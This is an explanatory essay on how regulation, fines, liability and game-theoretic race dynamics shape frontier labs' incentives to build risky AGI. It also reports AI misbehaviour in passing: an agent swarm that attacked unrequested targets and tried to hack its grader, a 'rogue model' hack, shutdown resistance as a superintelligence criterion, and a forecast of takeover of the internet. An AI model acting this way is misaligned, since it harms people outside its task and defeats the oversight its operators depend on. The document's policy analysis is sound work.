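# How regulation changes the incentives to build risky AGI: labs, supply chains, investors and research culture

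## What regulation would deter, and the routes by which it works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work at or above human level. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and some of the people who run them say that building it carelessly could be catastrophic. Governments have started to write rules for these companies. A few of the proposed rules would let an official halt a dangerous project. Most work less directly, by changing what a project costs, what it earns, what its builders can buy and what their colleagues think of them. If those changes discourage dangerous projects well enough, a government may not need to police every experiment.

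Superintelligence, a stronger notion than AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Despite the name, these labs are commercial firms with customers and investors. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models.

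Some sources define these terms differently. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, sets a lower bar for AGI, requiring human-level performance across "a wide range" of cognitive tasks but not necessarily all of them. The use of "superintelligence" varies even more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines it by particular abilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, these include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation and continuing to run when a human tries to switch the system off. Current models already meet at least one of these criteria, since they speed up AI research. President Trump's Executive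 Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on companies, but a federal notice about "SI" may now concern an ordinary chatbot.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building more capable AI systems, though writers differ on how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says the company has not reached that point. By May 2026, though, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, while people still did most of the work of choosing problems and judging results. In the looser sense, then, recursive self-improvement has begun. The difference matters to lawmakers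 because a ban on the strict version would not affect current practice.

The catastrophe people fear is that AI which helps to build AI could improve faster than people learn to understand and control it, until some system pursues aims its makers never intended and is capable enough to achieve them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rests the case partly on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of AI agents (systems that act by themselves over many steps) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They injured no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that an equally wayward, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That is one executive's forecast, and nobody has a good way to test it.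 The incident itself is a matter of record, though, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, also concludes that some once hypothetical dangers are now serious and documented.

Governments are divided. The European Commission requires providers of the most advanced models to address "loss of control" alongside chemical and biological attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that such models "create risks on an entirely new scale". Trump publicly emphasizes the danger of coming second. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at a White House event, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A government that believes this will hesitate over any rule that might slow its own companies, even if it accepts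 everything in the previous paragraph.

### What a frontier lab needs

Rules can affect a lab through the six things it depends on, nearly all of which other people control. Electricity is strictly part of compute, but it has its own row here because different companies provide it.

| What the lab needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD, the factories that make their chips, and the owners of data centres and cloud platforms |
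| Researchers | Universities and, very often, rival labs |
| Capital | Venture capital firms, large technology companies and, once a lab lists its shares, the stock market |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators |
| Customers | Businesses, consumers and governments |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators and courts, plus the local authorities that approve or refuse data centres |

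Legal permission differs from the others because a lab generally has it until a government takes it away. Customers are also an unusual case, because a lab that uses its best model for its own research, as in recursive self-improvement, has no buyer to reassure. CNAS counts a lab's internal use of its own models as a fourth market, alongside the three in the table, and warns that it is the hardest for governments to observe.

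People used to doubt that governments could regulate AGI through its physical inputs. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, cites McGinnis, who argued in 2010 that AGI research needs only a garage, while nuclear weapons need substantial infrastructure. He wanted governments to fund safe projects instead of regulating. Scherer in effect replied in 2015 that large corporations and governments were coming to dominate AI research, which made it easier to regulate. Scherer has turned out to be right about the frontier. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, power grid growth and the speed of connections between chips as things that might hold back progress, and all of them require far more than a garage. The CNAS paper also finds that a fairly small number of firms dominate both infrastructure and models, which leaves a regulator with fewer firms to oversee. The garage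 argument may still partly apply to developers behind the frontier who can cheaply copy what others discovered at great expense.

### Why a lab takes risks that other people pay for

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. A lab racing to AGI keeps most of the gain from building it first and bears only a small part of the harm if something goes wrong.

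Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab is deciding whether to skip three months of safety testing. Skipping it raises the lab's chance of building AGI first by ten percentage points. Being first is worth $1 trillion to the owners, so skipping gains them $100 billion on average. It also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $200 trillion, an average harm of $2 trillion. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If that is $1 trillion, their share of the average harm is $10 billion. Skipping the tests therefore earns the owners $90 billion on average, even though it loses about $1.9 trillion for everyone combined, owners included.

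This calculation doesn't assume that the owners are wicked or badly informed. It does leave out the harm they would suffer in a catastrophe beyond losing their shares, but even that might not make them careful, according to Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers behind a University of Chicago model of the race to AGI. A catastrophe caused by another firm would hit a lab whether or not it took part in the race, so staying out would not make it safer, and firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

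Labs also wouldn't capture all the benefits of AGI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if anything like that happened, patients would gain far more than any lab could charge them. So a rule that delays AGI also harms people who had no say in it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides of this debate is about how large that harm is compared with the risk that the delay removes.

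### Deterring, preventing, and how far to go

Deterrence means changing the expected losses and gains so that an actor chooses not to do something. A speed camera deters speeding, whereas a device that caps the engine's speed prevents it by making it physically impossible. In the invented example, a rule deters the lab only if it reduces the average return from skipping the tests by more than $90 billion. A $1 billion fine that the regulator imposes half the time reduces that return by only $0.5 billion, so the lab still skips the tests. A rule that made every rival keep to the same testing period might do much better without fining anyone, because the ten-point advantage from skipping would be harder to get.

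American bills contain both preventive and deterrent measures. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for, is close to pure prevention. It would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk". This is also prevention, but for the order to work, labs would have to fear some penalty for ignoring it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei combines the two ideas, calling for governments to have the power to "block or deter" the release of a dangerous model.

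Deterrence takes less effort from a government than direct intervention, because officials don't have to be present when a developer makes its decision. It works poorly on actors who don't expect to be around for the punishment. A fine due after a global catastrophe won't deter anyone, and a company that expects AGI to make it richer than any government may not worry much about fines.

Rules can also differ in whether they aim to stop, slow or redirect AI development. Stopping means that work on some class of system ceases, at least for a time. The Sanders-Casar bill would do this by barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks. Slowing delays such systems without ruling them out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) favours slowing and calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly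 because authoritarian states might then build the systems first. Redirecting changes what a lab works on without necessarily reducing how much work it does, for instance by making it worthwhile to move chips and staff from raw capability to safety research or serving customers.

These aims call for different rules, and people who seem to agree may want different ones. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed him. But Musk added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model internally to build the next one.

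### Culture, logistics and markets

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulations "shape market incentives and social behaviors". These are two of the routes by which a rule can change what labs do, and a third is the supply of physical goods.

Culture is what researchers and managers think is acceptable. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies that lost out. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and the story makes his own company look good. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow. Still, the mechanism is plausible where talent is scarce, and law can strengthen it, for example by protecting employees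 who report a danger.

Regulation can work through logistics, by limiting what a lab can buy, build and power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia may sell its H200 chips in China only to customers that the US Commerce Department has approved. A Chinese developer without that approval cannot lawfully buy them from Nvidia, regardless of its funding or its engineers' views on safety.

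Regulation can change which products are profitable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. If it passed, an agent that sometimes breaks into other people's computers would cost more to sell, and a lab would have a commercial reason to fix it before release.

A single measure often works by more than one route. In the November 2026 elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Such a measure can create a logistical obstacle by keeping a data centre off a particular site, and it also gives investors a reason to think harder about financing the next one.

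### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. On 29 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier labs come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers). All three laws mainly require labs to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents.

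Congress has passed no frontier-AI statute. The federal measure in place is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The FRONTIER Act is pending. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, once the new Democratic majorities take their seats in January. One of her changes is that the act would preempt, or override, only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one.

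## Why competing labs hurry, and which rules would slow them

The measures in force at the end of 2026 deal with safety practices and disclosure, and each lab still chooses its own pace. How much that matters depends on why labs hurry. Economists have studied this with game theory, in which each player picks its best move given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of moves that no player wants to change on its own. Most of the models have only two or three identical labs and no politics, so they can't forecast what OpenAI or Google will do next. They are more useful for checking whether a proposed rule would change a lab's reasons for hurrying.

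Several of them draw on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that model, each team chooses its level of safety once. More safety means slower work, the first team to finish wins, and a careless winner may cause a disaster that harms everyone. So each team cuts safety to improve its chances, expecting the others to do the same. How much they cut depends partly on "enmity", or how much a team would mind a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to companies, which may well prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, for instance if the disaster would wreck an economy they all depend on.

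### A disaster that both sides share

A newer model suggests that fear of disaster may not slow anyone down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two rivals who could each deploy AGI, and asks how valuable it must become before one of them does. Tan mostly has the United States and China in mind, but the algebra is the same for two labs. It uses five quantities:

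- V is the economic value of a safe AGI.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- D is the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe.
- S is the share of V that goes to whoever comes second.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.

The lab that deploys first expects to get (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, while its rival expects SπV − (1 − π)D. A lab goes first as soon as the first amount is larger than the second. Both amounts include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so D doesn't affect when a lab deploys. The lab deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), the deployment trigger.

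Suppose I = 1, D = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0, meaning the winner takes everything. The trigger is then 1.25. If V has reached 2, a lab that deploys expects 1.6 from the prize, minus 2 for the possible catastrophe and minus the cost of 1, for a total of −1.4. A lab that waits while its rival deploys expects −2, so deploying is better by 0.6. If D were 100, the two figures would be −19.4 and −20, and deploying would still be better by 0.6.

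Without a rival, the lab would wait until V reached 3.75, where it breaks even. The two labs together would want to wait until 6.25, because each would lose 10 in a catastrophe and a single lab counts only its own loss. Even the 6.25 figure excludes losses to everyone else. Tan calls the range from 1.25 to 3.75 the "suicide region" because labs in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger D widens the region by raising its upper limit but not its lower one.

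Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise everyone's estimate of D, which has no effect on the trigger. It would slow the race only if it frightened governments into changing the payoffs.

It could even make things worse if each lab believes it is the careful one. Say a lab thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 75% chance. Going first then reduces the harm the lab expects to suffer, and its trigger falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If it puts the rival at 70%, the trigger falls to zero and the lab deploys no matter how little the AGI is worth. Here D does matter, but a higher D makes labs hurry more, so the labs most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to rush. Tan sees this logic in how Amodei, Musk and Altman have all explained their part in the race.

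The result depends heavily on what the rival does when a lab waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys for certain, with the same odds of safety. If the rival instead held back half the time, and nobody was hurt when neither lab deployed, the waiting lab's expected loss would drop from 2 to 1 and the trigger would double to 2.5. Tan doesn't consider this case, but it shows that the cancellation is complete only if a lab thinks its own restraint is pointless. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe players who have not started racing yet, whereas today a rival's acceleration is a given, which may be true but doesn't follow from the algebra.

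The winner-takes-all assumption is also open to doubt. Tan sets S near zero because AGI would let its owner dominate every field, including the military. So far, though, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models, and none has shut the others out. If second place were worth 30% of the prize, the trigger in the example would be two and a half times as high, at 3.125.

### Deposits and shared prizes

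A private loss might deter a lab when a shared one can't. Tan proposes that a lab deposit a large sum with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond before it deploys AGI, and forfeit the money if it deploys unsafely. The lab has to pay in advance because nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster. Only the lab that deploys can lose the deposit, so this loss doesn't cancel out of its decision as a shared loss does. In the example, a deposit of 5 raises the trigger from 1.25 to 2.5, and a deposit of 20 raises it to 6.25, the social optimum. In general, the right deposit is 2D, where D is each player's loss from a catastrophe.

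Tan admits that no company could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal makes more sense for severe but survivable accidents, and a smaller deposit still moves the trigger in the right direction.

Tan's scheme is also inconsistent about when a lab loses its deposit. In the text, a lab forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equation, it loses the deposit only with probability 1 − π, the chance that the AGI is unsafe. If the loss were certain, as in the text, a deposit of 4 instead of 20 would be enough to raise an uncertified lab's trigger to 6.25. A regulator who followed the text could therefore ask for a far smaller deposit, especially where catastrophe is unlikely.

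But under the rule in the text, a certified lab gets its money back, and its trigger returns to I/π. The deposit's effect then depends on how informative the certificate is. If a certificate reliably meant that π was 0.99, labs would deploy at 1.01 and the social optimum would be 1.21, leaving little to correct. If certificates were easy to get and uninformative, the deposit would have no effect. On this reading, the deposit is mainly a way to make labs take a safety test seriously.

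Tan's other remedy is to reduce what a lab loses by coming second. If the second lab receives 40% of the prize, the trigger rises to 6.25 even without a deposit. At 50%, labs no longer have any reason to go first. Tan suggests doing this through a "windfall clause", an advance commitment to share the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

To slow the race, the payment has to go to the loser. O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed the windfall clause in 2020, wanted to distribute the benefits for the common good. But if the winner in the example gave 40% to the public and nothing to its rival, the trigger would rise only to 2.08, because coming second would be as bad as before. It is much harder to win political support for paying the loser. The loser also has to believe that it will be paid. A lab or country that dominated every field could refuse, so the sharing would need enforcement that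 still works after the race is over.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast three labs develop AI before any of them completes a "takeoff period". This period starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses its research share, the fraction of its compute used to make models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, so delay usually makes the period less dangerous.

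Gan finds two reasons why labs go faster than they would if they decided together. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all, but each lab considers only its own ruin when deciding whether to speed up. The second is that the labs are competing for a commercial prize, which an earlier lab is more likely to win. By Gan's numbers, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this competition, because one of the labs gets the prize however fast they all go.

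To compare the two, Gan calculates how much a month's delay must cut cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. With N labs, the required cut is Nr + κ(N − 1)w, where r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of getting money later), w is the prize as a share of the industry's total value, and κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, w = 0.5 and κ = 0.075. Labs deciding together would accept the delay for a 0.25% cut in cumulative hazard, which at such small values is about the same as a 0.25-point cut in the probability of catastrophe. The hazard externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the required cut and the contest adds 7.5, so a racing lab requires about 8.3%.

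A common rule limits every competing lab at once. Gan's version sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that is best for them jointly. This lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months, when the labs race, to 69 months. Gan also analyzes several weaker measures.

| Case | Research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
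| Every lab must spend 25% of compute on safety, but the race goes on | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by quietly speeding up again.

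Compulsory safety spending helps, but less than one might hope, partly because labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, until they have no compute left for customers. Gan's equations imply that the risk would be about 46% instead of 53.6% if labs kept their research share at 50%. Most of the remaining danger would therefore exist even if labs didn't race harder.

Gan uses these figures to judge the White House Accord, whose signatories promise safety controls and audits but say nothing about their pace. In Gan's model, labs under such an agreement race as fast as before because the reward for getting ahead is unchanged. Audits might still reduce the danger by raising safety spending or making safety research more productive. If they make safety research more productive, though, labs speed up, which cancels roughly 26% to 34% of the improvement. Turning the accord into law would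 make the audits compulsory but still leave the pace to the labs. Gan adds that the model can't show how well the audits would work.

A research share of 0.06% is less close to a ban than it sounds, because Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does with it. After 69 months the lab has nearly 3,000 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than all the compute it started with. But labs might not keep building data centres at that rate while capability research was nearly at a standstill.

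The 12-month version of the rule is closer to what a legislature might pass. It cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, which is lower than under the heavy safety requirement but still far above 6%. Any common rule also raises competition law questions, since labs that agree on a pace might then agree on prices.

### What Gan puts in

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both figures are that group's judgements. Gan also assumes the 50% research share and sets κ so that racing labs choose exactly that share. The size of the prize and the growth of compute are assumptions too. The model derives results from these assumptions, such as the 69 months and the small effect of one lab's restraint.

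Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier case. Racing labs accept a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 1.7%. That is nearly seven times the cut required under a common rule, down from 33 times.

The lower risk also changes which of the two forces matters more. At a 75% risk, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But because the two forces multiply each other, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. At a 25% risk, that average falls to 44%, so the externality matters slightly more. A government that believed the risk was 25% would have less reason to concentrate on the prize.

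The calibration breaks down if the risk is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past the 50% research share without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, but those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so their estimates should be lower than the figure the model requires. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

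The most important assumption is probably that more time for safety research makes AGI safer. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Gan sets that rate so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a pause would lower the risk to the same level. If researchers learned nothing in the extra months, delay would only mean living with dangerous systems for longer, and even labs deciding together would choose not to slow down. Gan also assumes a constant rate of learning. If safety researchers learn much more from advanced AI systems than from early ones, a delay near the start would reduce the risk less than the model implies.

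One result from Gan's model goes against most advice on AI safety. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger of the shared frontier it was advancing. Labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real open-source releases are very different because they come late and labs keep some work private. Foreign rivals can also read them, which the model leaves out.

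### More labs and fewer resources

Competition makes a race to AGI more dangerous in these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. This model is the basis for Dziuda's remark that firms may as well join a race that they all expect to leave them worse off.

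Gan gets a similar result in a model where each new lab brings its own compute. With two racing labs, the research share is 11% and the risk is 53%. The risk rises to 75% with three labs and 81% with four, by which point the labs are putting as much as they can into research. These figures assume that a new lab doesn't add danger just by existing. If it does, each lab may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

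Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that restricting firms' chips and money can make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger reverses when the market passes a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they expect to lose but race anyway.

According to the University of Chicago, extra resources may improve safety in markets with few competitors, because firms there have room to work on both speed and safety. Taking resources away from these firms would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

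This makes limits on compute harder to design, because a regulator would need to know which side of the critical size the industry is on, and that depends on what firms privately expect AGI to be worth to them. Their public statements are little help, since the same executives promise enormous benefits and warn of catastrophe. A delay may still be worth having even if it makes labs less careful, provided that people outside the labs use the time well. But the result is a reason not to assume that a shortage of chips always improves safety.

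The two models also differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. In the Chicago model, rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down a little. With three, at the prize size Gan chose, a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up. The Chicago economists recommend a publicly supported AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because they expect it to make private firms more cautious. That would work only if the private firms believed the public project could win.

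### When danger does slow a race

In Tan's model, each lab makes a single, irreversible decision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's changes. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger while the leading firm is level with it or behind. Once that firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

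The level of risk now affects whether firms race. They race when it is low, but when it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The lower boundary of this middle range is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

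Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's disagree because they make different assumptions about what a firm can achieve by waiting. In Tan's model, a lab that waits faces the same danger, because its rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leading firm that pauses reduces the danger for both, and it can expect a sensible rival to catch up and then slow down too. Frontier labs have watched each other's releases for years and can change course, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model for the period before AGI. Tan's model may fit better at the end, if there is a last step that nobody can reverse.

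Policy has the best chance of working in the middle range of risk, where both firms prefer restraint and each races only because it expects the other to. Even a modest rule with weak penalties might change those expectations. In the low-risk range, firms will race unless a rule penalizes it heavily. But "low" describes the risk to the firms, which count only their own lost profits.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the other firm knows nothing about it. If safety advances at half the top speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. When risk is high, restraint survives any delay, and when risk is low, it never survives. At intermediate risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. They therefore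 see value in outside evaluators who work inside a lab and track its unreleased models, and they name METR as an example.

Tan is less sure that openness helps. Reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to hurry early in a race, because a lab that saw its rival was far from finished could take its time. Near the end, a lab that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face that situation, because their race has no end and a firm that falls behind keeps earning. So if AGI turns out to be a single decisive prize, monitoring may need to be combined with something like prize-sharing.

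### Releasing too early, or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms release a product that might be unsafe. In its model, each of two firms can either release now and find out for certain whether its system is safe, or spend a period testing and learn less. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its system turns out to be safe.

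That advantage can make firms release too early, and the risk of early release grows as their systems become more alike. If one firm's system is safe, a similar rival's probably is too, so the rival will be a serious competitor next period, which makes a head start more valuable. Sometimes early release is an equilibrium only because each firm fears being left behind. This case resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

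Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from any accident the other has, so fewer firms release than would be best for them jointly. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from releasing too early, to holding back too much, to not releasing at all. Fudenberg and Koh also find that enough danger stops firms.

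This optimism depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system after one period with no further harm. That is reasonable for a faulty chatbot or a self-driving car, but not for a system that resists being switched off. If withdrawal is impossible, a firm that learns its system is unsafe can no longer use that knowledge to avoid harm.

Choi and colleagues also differ from Tan on how much a firm should pay when things go wrong. They set the ideal liability at D / (1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers, both as multiples of the firm's profit. If a disaster would cost ten times the firm's profit and consumers gain four times that profit from a safe product, the firm should pay for only a fifth of the harm. Full liability would discourage useful releases, because the firm would bear the whole loss but keep only part of the benefit. Tan's deposit of 2D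 doesn't account for the benefit to consumers, and it also has to counter the incentive to race.

In Choi and colleagues' model, by contrast, liability set at the ideal level would give the two firms the right incentives if they acted together, but each still wants to release before the other. Changing that would require shrinking the first-mover advantage or making the firms' systems less alike, and Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for either. They see this as a reason for direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU's AI Act.

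## Fines, liability and insurance

A fine puts a price on breaking a rule. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker gave the usual test of whether that price is high enough. A firm that cares only about money obeys a rule when p × F > G, where p is the chance that a regulator catches the firm and enforces the penalty, F is the penalty, and G is what the firm gains from breaking the rule.

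Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) puts the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. For a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine for a breach is at most $150 million, compared with monthly revenue of about $4.2 billion.

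The gain from a breach is less than a month's revenue, because customers would have paid for the old model anyway. Suppose skipping a required test brings a new model out a month early and raises that month's revenue by 10%, and half of the extra is profit. The firm gains about $210 million, so the breach is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of detection rose above 14%, a rate a competent regulator could probably achieve.

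In a race to AGI, a lab can expect to gain far more from a shortcut than it would lose in fines. The lab in the earlier example, which skipped three months of safety testing, expected to leave its owners $90 billion better off. Even if the Commission were certain to catch it and impose the maximum fine, the fine would take back less than 2% of that. EU fines might therefore deter shortcuts that a lab takes for ordinary commercial reasons, but hardly those it takes because it expects to win everything.

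### How large the fines are

American fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to report an incident or departing from the lab's own published safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In New York, an amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

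A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that penalties rise with repeated violations and with global annual revenue, but did not specify a percentage.

| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Time in which a $50 billion firm earns it |
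|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 11 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 11 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $20 million per violation | 3.5 hours |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of global revenue | 11 days |
| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Rises with revenue and repetition | Depends on the percentage |

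California came close to adopting a much tougher law than SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

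Small fines are less of a problem where anyone can check that a lab has complied. If a lab fails to publish its safety framework, any journalist can see that it is missing, so p is close to 1, and writing the document costs little. But an incident may be known only to insiders, and the lab could gain a lot by hiding it. In that case, protecting whistleblowers may do more good than raising the fine, since a tenfold rise in p deters as much as a tenfold rise in F. Fines also apply per violation, so a long series of breaches could cost more than the table implies.

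Anthropic's framework also includes an option that would let an agency bar a developer from deploying further models until it corrects its violations, which could hurt more than a fine. A draft federal bill based on the framework is narrower. The government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

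### Negligence and strict liability

Fines punish companies for breaking existing rules. Liability law makes a company pay the people it harms, so it can cover dangers that regulators didn't foresee. The usual claim in the United States is negligence. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and caused a legally recognised injury through that failure, according to Keith (2026) in *Panel*, an account of a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus.

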